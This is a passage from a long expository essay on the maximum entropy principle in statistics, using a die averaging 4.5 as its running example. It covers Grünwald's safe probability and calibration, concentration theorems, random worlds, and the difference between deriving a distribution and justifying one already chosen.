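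That further requirement does not determine which parts to treat alike. In their example, the three floors have four, three and two rooms. Weighting the rooms equally gives the floors weights of 4, 3 and 2, so rooms and floors cannot both be weighted equally. Grünwald in effect treats the floors alike because the information is about them, but this does not show that the floors are equally likely to be occupied.

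Suppose someone can see only the total of two dice and knows that its expected value is 8. Maximum entropy gives a total of 12 a probability of 0.144 if the eleven possible totals start with equal weights, and 0.061 if the 36 combinations of faces do. Grünwald would use the combinations if he knew that there were two dice, because their symmetry makes them a natural set of outcomes to weight equally. Someone who did not know would get 0.144 however the problem was described, but this consistency does not make 0.144 a good estimate.

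A more serious problem is that irrelevant information can change the answer. Suppose the die with an expected score of 4.5 lands in the square tray again, where the spots of a six can form either two rows or two columns, and we learn that these two patterns are equally likely. We learn nothing from this about how often a six comes up, but it adds a second constraint. The constrained functions now have seven possible combinations of values instead of six, because each pattern of the six has its own combination. If we give all seven equal weights, the probability of a six rises from 0.347 to 0.420. If we keep the original weights and split the six's weight evenly between its two patterns, the probability stays at 0.347.

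Ichiki's *Inferring Microscopic Explanatory Structures from Observational Constraints via Large Deviations* (2026) also derives the reference measure from how we observe a system. For example, if the measuring procedure treats the labels 0 and 1 symmetrically, each gets probability 1/2 before any data come in. But different events can produce the same label, so Ichiki assumes an uninformative prior over the events. That leaves the old question of which events to treat as equally likely.

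Equal weights on the values of φ are therefore a convention, but a better one than equal weights on whatever list someone writes down, because people with the same information will at least give the same answers.

### Three questions about the die

The table shows how the grades apply to three questions about the die with an expected score of 4.5. We observe nothing before the throw, and the die may land on either half of a tabletop.

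| Quantity to predict | Maxent's answer | Values that fit the constraint | Grade with any weights | Grade with equal weights on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of twice the score plus one | 10 | Only 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Probability of a six | 0.347 with equal weights on the scores | 0 to 0.7 | Ill-defined | Well-defined |
| Probability of landing on the left half | Depends on the weights | 0 to 1 | Ill-defined | Ill-defined |

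Twice the score plus one is an affine function of the score, so its expected value is 2 × 4.5 + 1 = 10 for every die in C. Maxent also gives 10, but we can calculate this without it.

The score does not determine where the die lands. With equal weights, maxent gives the left half a probability of 1/2 if we list the outcomes as two halves, but 2/3 if we list them as two left quarters and a right half. Giving each score a total weight of 1 does not help, because we can still divide that weight between the two halves as we like.

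The probability of a six, 0.347, is the most interesting of the three because the constraint alone does not determine it, yet it does not depend on how we divide up each score. A person who accepts equal weights on the scores, whether because of the die's symmetry or as a convention, can defend this number against someone with a longer list of outcomes, but not as a prediction that sixes will come up about 35% of the time.

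Van Enk shows that the probability of a six also depends on what we are uncertain about. He maximizes entropy over the possible chances of the faces, rather than over the six faces, starting from a flat measure on those chances. With an expected score of 4.5, a six has a probability of 0.380, with a standard deviation of 0.214. If he instead conditions a flat prior over the chances on an average of 4.5 over a very large number of throws, he gets 0.342, with a standard deviation of 0.196. He considers it somewhat futile to argue about which of the three numbers is the most reasonable when the uncertainty is so large. The standard deviations also depend on the flat measure, which he chose because it looked natural.

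He contrasts the die with a physical system such as a gas, for which quantum mechanics determines how to count the states. For such a system, 𝓜 has only one member, so every maxent prediction is at least well-defined.

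## Distributions that are safe for some predictions only

A maxent prediction can be well-defined and still be wrong. In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald sets aside the choice of weights and asks which of a distribution's predictions we can rely on. The distribution may come from maxent, a Bayesian calculation or any other source. He calls it a *pragmatic distribution* because a forecaster uses it to choose actions and estimate how well they will turn out, while admitting from the start that another distribution might predict better. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, uses a pragmatic distribution.

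Let C be the set of distributions that could be the true one, and let Q be the pragmatic distribution. Roughly speaking, Q is *safe* for a prediction if, whichever distribution in C is true, the prediction does as well on average as it would if Q were true. A prediction can be bad even when Q is safe for it. For example, Q is safe if it implies an average loss of two euros a day and the average loss is two euros a day under every distribution in C.

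### A clue of unknown value

Suppose U is either 0 or 1, and a forecaster knows that it is 1 with probability 0.9. Before predicting U she sees V, which is also 0 or 1. She suspects that the two are linked but doesn't know how. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) describes a doctor in this position, who learns a patient's address before deciding whether the patient has flu or tuberculosis. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know which.

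Here C contains every joint distribution of U and V in which U is 1 with probability 0.9. If the forecaster sees V = 1, it is natural to condition each of these distributions on it. U is then certainly 1 if V always equals U, and certainly 0 if V is always the opposite of U. Every probability in between is also possible, so the forecaster's 0.9 becomes a range from 0 to 1. The same happens if she sees V = 0. This is another case of *dilation*, in which the range of possible probabilities widens whatever one observes. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, investigated when it occurs.

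Dilation can cost a forecaster money. Suppose a ticket costs 85 cents and pays one euro if U = 1. A forecaster who buys it without looking at V has an expected gain of 5 cents. A forecaster who looks at V, conditions on it and guards against the worst case faces an expected loss of up to 85 cents, so she declines. She would decline whatever the value of V, so she should be willing to pay up to 5 cents not to see it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before making a decision.

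The alternative is to ignore V and keep announcing 0.9. This is safe in the following sense. For every function g of U, every P in C and every value v,

E_P[g(U)] = E_Q[g(U) | V = v].

This is because all the distributions in C give U the same marginal probabilities, and Q gives U those same probabilities after either value of V. If an action's payoff depends only on U, its average is therefore exactly what the forecaster expects.

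The guarantee no longer holds if the stakes depend on V. Suppose a second seller offers the same ticket, but only when V = 1. The forecaster still expects to gain 5 cents on each ticket. The table shows her average gain if she buys every ticket offered.

| True link between U and V | Chance that U = 1 when V = 1 | Gain per ticket, on sale every time | Gain per ticket, on sale only when V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
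| V always equals U | 1 | 5 cents | 15 cents |
| No link | 0.9 | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| V is always the opposite of U | 0 | 5 cents | −85 cents |

In the last row, V = 1 is very bad news, but it happens only one time in ten. The other nine times, U is certain to be 1, and the tickets she buys then make up for the losses. The second seller doesn't offer those tickets.

Predictions about U and V together are also unsafe. Under Q, U and V differ with probability 0.9 when V = 0 and 0.1 when V = 1. If V in fact always equals U, the forecaster will wrongly expect them to differ in 18% of cases.

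Dilation is therefore not always a mistake. Grünwald and Halpern repeat Peter Walley's example of a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The second toss has an even chance of landing heads before the first is made, but once the first has landed, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who can bet on the second toss only when the first lands heads knows nothing useful about it, so the range from 0 to 1 describes their position correctly. The range is right for the second seller's tickets, and the single number 0.9 is right for the first seller's.

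As with the earlier signal whose connection with the outcome was unknown, ignoring V gives the smallest worst-case expected loss if the loss depends only on U. But the forecaster can learn from past cases how V depends on U. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior over the ways in which it could. With no past cases, she gives a probability of 0.9 that U is 1, whatever V is. After one case in which U and V were both 1, she raises this probability to 0.923 if V is 1 again. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern find that with few past cases, such adjustments can do worse in the worst case than ignoring V. With many past cases, they do nearly as well in the worst case and much better in most other situations.

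### From validity down to averages

The strongest kind of safety is *validity*. A distribution is valid if it gives U the true probabilities after every observation:

P(U | V = v) = Q(U | V = v) for every P in C and every v.

A valid distribution is safe for any bet on U, even if the stakes depend on V. But a valid distribution exists only if U depends on V in the same way under every distribution in C, and a forecaster with partial information can seldom be sure of that.

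A weaker condition is that Q gives the true expected value of U after every observation, even if Q is wrong about the rest of the distribution. Grünwald calls this *squared-error optimality*, because the expected value is the best estimate when the loss is the squared error. His example is a statistical model that predicts one quantity from another and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors have some other shape but still average zero, the model may be wrong about how often large errors occur. Its estimates are still the best possible, as long as it has the right average for each value of the observed quantity.

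*Calibration* is weaker than validity in a different way. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days when she announces a 10% chance of rain, on 70% of the days when she announces 70%, and so on. For every P in C and every distribution q that she sometimes announces,

P(U | she announces q) = q.

Suppose she knows that it rains on 70% of days with low pressure and 10% of days with high pressure. She also records the wind direction, but doesn't know how it affects the chance of rain. If she announces 0.7 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is high, her forecasts are calibrated, even if it rains on every low-pressure day with a west wind. If a ticket costs 65 cents and pays one euro when it rains, someone who buys one whenever she announces 0.7 will gain 5 cents a ticket on average, but this isn't guaranteed for someone who buys only on those days when the wind is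 also in the east.

This explains the second of the four grades for maxent, which Grünwald named in 2000 but did not discuss. A guess had that grade if it was right given some coarser observation and took no account of anything else. In the weather example, the coarser observation is the pressure without the wind. Grünwald proves that a distribution is calibrated in the weather forecaster's sense if and only if such a coarser observation exists. (His theorem is about whole distributions, while the grade was about expected values, for which he says a similar result holds.)

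Suppose the announcements are right given some coarser observation, which sorts the days into groups, such as all the low-pressure days. The days with a particular announcement make up one or more of these groups. The announcement is right within each group, so it is right for all of those days together. Conversely, if the forecaster is calibrated, her announcement can itself serve as the coarser observation, because what she saw determines it and it is right for the days that share it.

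In the example with U and V, the coarser observation contains no information, and the forecaster announces 0.9 every time. The same is true of the earlier maxent guess that the die averages 4.5 on each half of the table.

*Confidence safety* is weaker than calibration. Suppose a scientist measures an unknown quantity θ ten times, with independent errors from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and gets an average of m. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a way to get a distribution for θ from such data without a prior. Here the distribution is a bell curve centred on m with a standard deviation of about 0.32. It gives 95% probability to the range from m − 0.62 to m + 0.62, and whatever the value of θ, 95% of such experiments produce a range that contains it. The distribution is therefore safe for statements about these ranges.

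But it is not safe for every bet on θ. Suppose a one-dollar ticket pays two dollars if θ is positive. The scientist buys one whenever m is positive, because the distribution then gives θ a better than even chance of being positive. If θ is really −0.1 in every experiment, m will be positive in about 38% of them, and every ticket will lose. Fisher later treated these distributions as ordinary probabilities that he could use for anything, which Grünwald says cannot be right. (The usual answer to the Monty Hall puzzle is safe in a related sense, because switching wins two thirds of the time, as expected, whatever the host's habits.)

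Further down the hierarchy, only averages over all observations have to be right. For every P in C,

E_P[E_Q[U | V]] = E_P[U],

so the average of the announced expected values equals the true average. Grünwald calls such a distribution *unbiased*. Suppose a forecaster knows only that it rains on half of all days and that the pressure is low on half of all days. If she announces 0.6 when it is low and 0.4 when it is high, her announcements average 0.5, and she correctly expects 50 rainy days in every 100. But it might rain on every high-pressure day and on no others, so nobody should bet on single days at her odds.

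The weakest kind of safety requires only that the true average lie between the lowest and highest announcements. If the forecaster did not know how often the pressure was low, her announcements would be safe only in this sense. They might average anything from 0.4 to 0.6, but she could still say that the true proportion of rainy days lies in that range.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theory of safety does not justify the most interesting maxent predictions. When there is nothing to observe before the throw, even the weakest kind of safety would require the maxent probability of a six, 0.347, to be correct for every die with an expected score of 4.5, which it isn't. Equal weights on the scores make this probability well-defined, but the theory of safety has no equivalent of that grade. The maxent distribution is safe for predicting the average score and the forecaster's own logarithmic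 loss, but both were already in the top grade.

Every guarantee also assumes that C contains the true distribution. If U is 1 only 80% of the time, the forecaster who buys every 85-cent ticket will lose an average of 5 cents per ticket instead of gaining 5. She cannot detect this error from the definitions, because they take C as given.

A safe distribution can be useless. Grünwald remarks that a forecaster in the Netherlands who announced a 50% chance of rain every day would be approximately calibrated. A forecaster who works with sets of distributions can be even less informative by always answering that any probability is possible. Grünwald and Halpern therefore look for rules that are calibrated and as precise as calibration allows. They prove that such a rule always conditions on some grouping of the observations, like the forecaster who uses pressure and ignores wind. In Monty Hall,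 the only groupings are to ignore which door the host opened or to condition on it in full. Neither leads to always switching, which is the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, so insisting on calibration can mean giving up that plan. Grünwald writes that safety is not enough without some form of optimality, and that his main goal for future work is to study how the two are connected.

Grünwald also hopes the theory could put limits on default priors. Harold Jeffreys's widely used prior for the bias of a coin makes a chance of heads below 0.01 ten times as probable as one between 0.495 and 0.505. Grünwald expects that most statisticians who use this prior would refuse to bet accordingly before seeing any tosses. They need a way to say which bets they would accept, and he suggests that safety could provide one, but he has not worked out the details.

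Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a *safety statement* that lists the conclusions one may draw from it and how reliable each is. In 2016 he thought his own formulation was "too complicated to have any realistic hopes" of achieving this, but he hoped someone could simplify it.

The idea has led to a more usable method in hypothesis testing. Grünwald's 2016 paper outlines an approach that measures the evidence against a hypothesis by how much a gambler wins at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If a coin is fair, for example, a gambler who starts with one euro has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. A researcher who rejects the hypothesis when that happens will reject a true one at most 5% of the time, even if she decides when to stop as the results come in. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen-Wijkstra (2019) developed such tests, including one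 for averages and one for two-by-two tables of counts, and suggested that the tests might be acceptable to all three of the main schools of statistical testing. The tests are simpler than the full theory because they only have to limit how often a researcher rejects a true hypothesis.

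## From observed averages to estimated probabilities

The guarantees for maxent and for safe distributions all assume that the constraint set contains the true distribution. In Jaynes's original puzzle, we don't know whether it does, because we are told that the die averaged 4.5 over some number of past throws, not that its expected score is 4.5. We have to give probabilities for the next throw from that average.

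People who use maxent usually treat the observed average as if it were the expected value. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls a rule for turning data into a constraint on probabilities a *constraint rule*. He finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory and points out that maxent can give very different probabilities under other rules.

If someone throws a die once and gets a six, the average is 6, and the usual rule implies that the die always shows a six. With more throws the rule is less absurd, but it still doesn't allow for chance variation in the average. Suppose 20 throws averaged 4.5. Under the maxent distribution a single score has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the average of 20 scores has a standard error of about 0.34. A more cautious rule might require only that the expected score be within two standard errors of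 the average, or between 3.82 and 5.18. The maxent distribution then has an expected score of 3.82, the end of the range nearest 3.5, and the probability of a six is 0.216 instead of 0.347.

The two rules get closer as the number of throws grows, and with 1,000 throws the cautious one gives 0.326. If the throws are independent and the die doesn't change, the law of large numbers makes the average a good estimate of the expected score. That supports the constraint, but it gives no reason to choose the maxent distribution over the others that satisfy it. Jaynes and others turned to counting to justify that choice.

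### Throwing probability into boxes

In 1962 Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a derivation of maxent that doesn't start from any measure of uncertainty. Wallis divides the total probability of 1 into n equal pieces and throws each piece at random into one of m boxes, one for each outcome. If nᵢ pieces land in box i, outcome i gets probability nᵢ/n. If the result violates the constraints, he discards it and starts again. He then asks which acceptable result is the most probable.

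The number of ways to get the counts n₁, …, nₘ is

W = n! / (n₁! n₂! … nₘ!).

With 20 pieces and an expected score of 4.5, ten pieces can go in box 4 and ten in box 5 in 184,756 ways. Counts of 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7 in boxes 1 to 6 can arise in about 168 billion ways, more than any other counts with the same expected score. These counts give a six a probability of 7/20, or 0.35, very close to the maxent value of 0.347.

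For large numbers, Stirling's approximation replaces ln k! with k ln k − k. The terms without logarithms cancel, because the counts add up to n, and this leaves

(1/n) ln W ≈ −Σ (nᵢ/n) ln (nᵢ/n),

which is the entropy. *monkeys and multiplicity* (2013), a blog post that tells the story with monkeys and stones, goes through the same steps. As the pieces get smaller, the most probable acceptable result approaches the maxent distribution. *What is the question that MaxEnt answers?* (2000) proves that maxent is only this limiting case, so with a limited number of pieces the most probable result can be slightly different.

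The derivation explains where the formula for entropy could come from, but it is less persuasive as a reason to adopt the answer. A die does not get its probabilities from pieces falling into boxes. Giving each piece the same chance of landing in each box also amounts to choosing equal weights, so the result still depends on the list of outcomes.

### A thousand throws averaging 4.5

Jaynes applied the same counting to actual throws, using all sequences of 1,000 throws whose average is exactly 4.5. The number of sequences with given frequencies grows roughly as e^(NH), where N is the number of throws and H is the entropy of the frequencies, so a small difference in entropy makes a very large difference in the number of sequences. The probabilities of the linear forecast have an entropy only 0.018 nats below the maximum, yet about 70 million times as many sequences have the maxent frequencies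 as have the linear ones.

In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, Jaynes (1979) recalls finding a more exact result while checking an old computer program on the dice records of the nineteenth-century astronomer Rudolf Wolf. He noticed that N times the shortfall in entropy was always half of chi-squared, a standard measure of how badly a model fits observed counts.

Loukas and Chung (2022), in *Entropy-based Characterization of Modeling Constraints*, prove a general version. Let ΔH be the difference between the maximum entropy and the entropy of a sequence's frequencies. If all the sequences that satisfy the constraints are equally likely and N is large, 2NΔH follows a chi-squared distribution. Its number of degrees of freedom is the number of outcomes minus the number of independent constraints, including the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. For the die this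 is 6 − 2 = 4. A chi-squared quantity with four degrees of freedom is below 9.49 in 95% of cases, so in 95% of the sequences

ΔH < 9.49/(2 × 1,000) = 0.0047 nats.

Nearly all the sequences have an entropy above 1.609, close to the maximum of 1.614, which is Jaynes's *concentration* result. In about 95% of the sequences, a six comes up between 327 and 368 times.

He stated an important condition, that the analysis must include "all the constraints actually operating in the random experiment". In an example from Grünwald's 2008 paper, we also learn that the die shows 4 half the time and 5 the other half. This agrees with the average of 4.5 but rules out the vast majority of the sequences we were counting. The remaining sequences concentrate around the new maxent distribution instead. From the average alone, we could not have known that the die's sequence belonged to a tiny minority.

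### Were the sequences equally likely?

Taken literally, the assumption that all sequences were equally likely beforehand means that the die is fair and the throws are independent. But a fair die has less than one chance in 10⁷⁷ of averaging 4.5 or more over 1,000 throws. Anyone who saw that average should conclude that the die was not fair and that the sequences were therefore not equally likely.

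The argument can be modified so that it doesn't require a fair die. If a die's probabilities are proportional to e^(λx), the probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on its total, whatever the value of λ. All sequences of that length that average 4.5 are then equally likely given that average, a fact Grünwald uses in his proof. But this version assumes that the die's probabilities have the exponential form, which is most of what we were supposed to learn from maxent.

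Other assumptions lead to much less certainty. If we start, as van Enk did, with a uniform prior over all possible sets of probabilities for the faces, we remain quite unsure of the probability of a six, even if the average comes from a very large number of throws. Starting with a strong preference for dice with high entropy would remove most of this uncertainty, but that preference would need its own justification.

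Treating all combinations as equally likely can also go wrong when one thing causes another. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, retells a puzzle about three people invited to a party. A and B decide independently whether to go. C will phone the host first and stay at home if both of them are going. This rules out one of the eight combinations of guests. If the other seven are equally likely, the probability that A goes falls from 1/2 to 3/7, as if C's plan could influence A's decision. Janzing instead assigns probabilities to the causes first. Each of the four combinations for A and B gets probability 1/4, which is then divided equally among the choices still open to C.

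### The recorded throws and the next one

Even if all sequences were equally likely, concentration would not answer Jaynes's question about the next throw, because it describes only the throws that produced the average. A commenter on the forum post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* suggested a way to forecast the next throw using only probability theory. We find the probability of each past sequence given the average, then average the sequences' forecasts for the next throw, weighted by those probabilities.

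If all sequences of 1,001 throws are equally likely, the first 1,000 provide no information about the last. Every face has a probability of 1/6 on the next throw, whatever the earlier average was. This is awkward for maxent, because the same assumption gives 0.347 for the recorded throws.

The counting does support a probability of about 0.347 that a throw picked at random from the 1,000 was a six. Van Campenhout and Cover proved a theorem of this kind in 1981, the *conditional limit theorem*. Given the average of a sample, the probabilities for its first outcome approach the maxent distribution as the sample grows.

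This also affects the dispute over conditioning. A forecaster can condition on "these 1,000 throws averaged 4.5" because it corresponds to a set of sequences, whereas "the expected score is 4.5" does not correspond to any set of outcomes. Conditioning on the observed average gives nearly the same probabilities as maxent for one of the 1,000 throws, but different probabilities for the next throw. Uffink likewise considers the choice of constraint rule crucial to whether the two methods conflict.

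### Random worlds

Counting works better when the case we want to predict is among those the statistic describes. Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, consider a doctor who knows that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, that everyone with hepatitis has jaundice, and that about 25% of patients have blue eyes. How strongly should the doctor believe that Eric, a child with jaundice, has hepatitis?

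In their *random-worlds* method, a world is a complete description of N individuals, including which properties each one has and which one is Eric. All worlds start out equally likely. The doctor discards those that contradict what she knows, and her degree of belief is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which Eric has hepatitis. Since she may not know N, she uses the value that this fraction approaches as N grows.

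The method gives a probability of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis, and the fact that he is a child makes no difference. The probability that he has blue eyes is 0.25. The probability of both is 0.2, because the method treats eye colour and hepatitis as independent when there is no evidence that they are connected.

Each world has an entropy, calculated from the proportions of individuals with each combination of properties. As N grows, worlds with high entropy vastly outnumber the others, so one can often find the degree of belief by maximizing entropy instead of counting worlds. Grove and colleagues proved this for a much richer language than earlier writers had used, but only for properties of single individuals, such as having jaundice. When the doctor's information includes relations, such as who infected whom, the connection with entropy seems to disappear. Grove and colleagues suspect that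 maximum entropy then has no role, although counting worlds still makes sense.

The method still depends on treating all worlds as equally likely, and on the doctor's vocabulary. But it doesn't require an inference from past throws to the next one, because Eric is one of the patients the percentages describe.

### A game on whole samples

In the single-outcome game, Nature chooses a distribution with the required expected value. Grünwald noted in 2008 that practical problems usually start from an observed average instead, and he analysed a game that fits them better. In this game, Nature chooses a sequence of n outcomes with exactly the given average. The forecaster announces a probability for every possible sequence and incurs the logarithmic loss on the one Nature has chosen.

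If the forecaster knows n and the outcomes have equal weights, the safest forecast gives equal probability to every sequence with the right average and none to the others. The maxent forecast treats the throws as independent, so it gives some probability to sequences with other averages. For 1,000 throws averaging 4.5, the maxent forecaster loses 1,613.6 nats in total, while the safest forecast loses about 1,608.8, a difference of about 0.005 nats a throw. With k independent constraints, the total difference grows like (k/2) ln n, so the difference per outcome tends to zero as n grows.

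Grünwald uses concentration theorems to connect the game with maxent. The safest forecast in the game is the one we get by conditioning on the average, and the theorems show how close it is to the maxent forecast. He proves that the two give nearly the same probabilities to any event involving only the first m outcomes, provided that m/n goes to zero as n grows. They can't agree about every event in the whole sample. If we know the average and the first 999 of 1,000 throws, for instance, we can work out the last one, which the maxent forecaster would still treat as random.

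The forecaster often doesn't know n, the number of throws. Someone who plans for 1,000 throws gives probability zero to any sequence whose average after 1,000 throws isn't 4.5. If the average of such a sequence reaches 4.5 later, the loss is infinite. Grünwald proves that maxent has the smallest worst-case loss per outcome over all sequences, of any length, that satisfy the constraints.

With one or two constraints, no forecast has a lower total loss than maxent on every sufficiently long sequence that satisfies them. With three or more, some forecast does, and the difference grows without limit. One such forecast mixes the safest forecasts for all possible lengths. Not knowing the length n adds at most about ln n nats to its loss, while conditioning on the averages removes (k/2) ln n, where k is the number of constraints. The reduction exceeds the addition when k is at least 3. As Grünwald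 says, this challenges the justification for maxent to some extent, though the advantage per outcome still shrinks to zero.

All of these results apply to samples that satisfy the constraints. They give a good reason to use maxent when compressing a file with known averages. But if the average describes past throws and the forecaster will be penalized for mistakes about future ones, Nature can produce a different average, and the guarantee no longer applies.

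### Constraints that hold only roughly

Exact constraints can be impossible to satisfy. No sequence of 999 throws averages exactly 4.5, because the total would have to be 4495.5, which is not a whole number. Grove and colleagues note that if "80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" were exactly true, the number of patients with jaundice would have to be a multiple of five. In their language, "80%" therefore means "within some small tolerance of 80%".

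Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, make concentration more practical by using tolerances. The user chooses how closely the constraints must hold, how far the frequencies may be from the maxent distribution, and what fraction of sequences may be further away. Their theorems give a sample size beyond which concentration holds within these limits. If the tolerance on the constraints is too large compared with the one on the frequencies, there may be no concentration. They also suggest using the tolerance on the constraints because a constraint based on past observations will hold only approximately in future ones.

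Some concentration is visible even in very small samples. Oikonomou and Grünwald list the 243 ways to put five balls into three bins. Only six of the 21 possible sets of counts leave no bin empty, but they account for 150 of the 243 ways.

Tolerances don't determine how to combine uncertain constraints into a single answer. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), a NASA note, lists three approaches that Jaynes considered: treat the measured values as exact, extend maxent to include uncertainty about them, or add constraints on the variance. Jaynes dismissed the second as ad hoc, but the note argues that it is the only one of the three that follows from the laws of probability. This seems right, at least as a criticism of the first. An average of 4.5 from 20 throws is much weaker evidence than the same average from 20,000, but treating the average as exact gives the same maxent answer for both.

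Someone who still has the individual throws should use more than their average. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) argues that a general method must be able to combine constraints on expected values with direct observations.

### Too many averages, or the wrong one

Imposing every average we can calculate doesn't necessarily improve the estimate, because each average contains some sampling error, which maxent reproduces. Loukas and Chung point out that if we constrain the frequency of every outcome, the maxent distribution is just the observed frequencies. If a die showed no ones in 20 throws, the estimated probability of a one would then be zero, and a forecaster who announced that probability would face an infinite loss if a one came up.

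In *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a forum discussion, one participant warned that using thousands of statistics from a few hundred observations would *overfit* the data, or fit chance patterns as well as real regularities. Another replied that this would be the user's fault, because maxent assumes that we know the statistics we give it. The first answered that, in practice, we never know any statistic of the true distribution with complete confidence. Both are right, so we need ordinary statistics to help decide which constraints to impose when we use maxent.

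Loukas and Chung propose keeping only constraints that we can distinguish from sampling noise. Suppose the average of 1,000 throws of a die is 4.5, and we are considering adding the frequency of sixes as a second constraint. If the maxent distribution for the average is correct, the second constraint will lower the maximum entropy by more than 0.0019 nats only about 5% of the time. With 360 sixes, the entropy falls by 0.0007 nats, so the first constraint is enough. With 400, it falls by 0.013 nats, which is good evidence that the distribution based on the average alone is wrong.

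The first participant also objected that choosing a statistic is subjective. If someone notes only that 40 of 100 throws showed a one or a two, maxent gives each of those faces a probability of 0.2 and each of the other four 0.15, which is very different from the answer for an average of 4.5. But the two statistics can't come from the same throws, because a die that shows a one or a two 40% of the time can average at most 4.4. A clearer example for the objection is 100 throws that average 4.5, of which 20 show a one or a two.

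| Statistic used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% ones and twos | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Average of 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| 20% ones and twos | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average of 4.5 and 20% ones and twos | 0.069 | 0.131 | 0.061 | 0.115 | 0.217 | 0.407 |

The last three rows could describe the same 100 throws, yet the estimated probability of a six ranges from 0.200 to 0.407. In thermodynamics, as the same participant observed, we know from physical theory that average energy is the right statistic, but we have no comparable reason to summarize a die by its average score.

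### What to report

If a die averaged 4.5 over 1,000 throws, the maxent probability of a six is 0.347, with equal weights on the faces and the average as the only constraint. A careful report would state these assumptions along with the estimate. It would also say that the average allows any proportion of sixes from 0 to 0.7 in the recorded throws, and that sampling error raises the upper limit for the die's true chance of a six to about 0.73.

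The report should also state which prediction the number is for. Staking 0.347 of one's money on a six is part of a betting plan that earns exactly 0.178 nats a throw over the recorded throws at odds of 6 for 1, whatever order the throws came in. The same number is a good estimate of the fraction of those throws that were sixes if all sequences with that average were equally likely. Using it as the probability of a six on the next throw requires some further reason to think that the die's chances are close to the maxent ones.

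## Deriving a distribution and justifying one already chosen

In the die puzzle, the information comes first and maxent turns it into a distribution. In practice, people often choose a distribution first, because it is familiar or easy to calculate with, and later justify it by saying that it maximizes entropy under certain constraints. The mathematics is the same either way, but this justification works only if there is a good reason for the constraints.

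### The die and the bell curve

In the *deriving use* of maxent, someone starts from constraints they have independent reason to believe and obtains a distribution from them. For example, we knew the die's expected score was 4.5 before anyone proposed a distribution, and the list of six faces came from the shape of the die.

In the *justifying use*, someone starts from a model and defends it by naming constraints under which it has the greatest entropy. Suppose an engineer records the errors of a machine that cuts metal rods, and models them with a normal distribution because its formulas are simple. When a colleague asks why the errors should follow that distribution, she answers that, of all distributions with a given mean and variance, the normal has the greatest entropy and so assumes the least.

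Her mathematics is right. For a continuous quantity, the logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the announced density at the value that occurs. For a normal density with mean μ and variance σ², this is

½ ln (2πσ²) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²).

The second term has an expected value of ½ under every distribution with that mean and variance. The normal is therefore an equalizer, with an expected loss of ln σ + 1.419 nats, and the proof for the die also applies here.

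The engineer still has to justify using the mean and variance as the constraints. If only the mean is known, no distribution on the whole number line has the greatest entropy, as *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (2022) notes, because spreading the distribution out always increases its entropy. She needs another constraint, but it doesn't have to be the variance. If the errors average zero and she fixes the average absolute error instead of the average squared error, maxent gives the *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. When the two distributions have the same variance, an error of at least four standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 15,800 under the normal and 1 in 286 under the Laplace. She can calculate either average from her record. *Measurement Invariance, Entropy, and Probability* (2010) points out that mathematically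 any properly formed constraint will do, though people often treat quantities like the mean and variance as the natural ones.

The distinction between deriving and justifying is not the same as Grünwald's four grades, and he does not draw it. His grades classify predictions once we have a constraint set and some reference measures. The two uses differ in where the constraints came from, and either can lead to predictions that are certain to be right if the constraints hold, or to predictions that may be far off. The table compares the die with a normal model of rod errors that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 mm. (Grünwald's definitions assume a finite list of outcomes, so strictly the errors would have to be rounded and limited in size.)

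| Prediction | Derived: the die | Chosen: the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints settle it | Twice the score plus one averages 10 | The squared error averages 4 mm² |
| The constraints leave it open | A six has probability 0.347 (anything from 0 to 0.7 is possible) | An error of 8 mm or more has probability 1 in 15,800 (anything from 0 to 1 in 16 is possible) |

A machine reaches the limit of 1 in 16 if it is exactly right 15 times in 16 and 8 mm off the rest of the time, too long as often as too short. The predictions in the top row are right only if the constraints hold. If the true standard deviation is 3 mm, the squared error averages 9 mm², so the prediction of 4 mm² is wrong even though it is in Grünwald's top grade.

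### A constraint for every distribution

*On the inverse problem of entropy maximizations* (1976) asks which constraints would make a given probability density the one with the greatest entropy. When the list of outcomes is finite, there is always an answer. Let p be any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability, and let C contain every distribution q for which

−Σ q(x) ln p(x) = H(p).

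The constraint is that the quantity −ln p(x) has the same expected value as it has under p itself, so p belongs to C. For any q in C, the information inequality gives

H(q) ≤ −Σ q(x) ln p(x) = H(p),

with equality only if q = p. So p has more entropy than any other distribution in C.

This reverses the order of Grünwald and Dawid's equalizer proof, because we start with the distribution and then define the set so that the distribution has the same expected loss under every member of the set.

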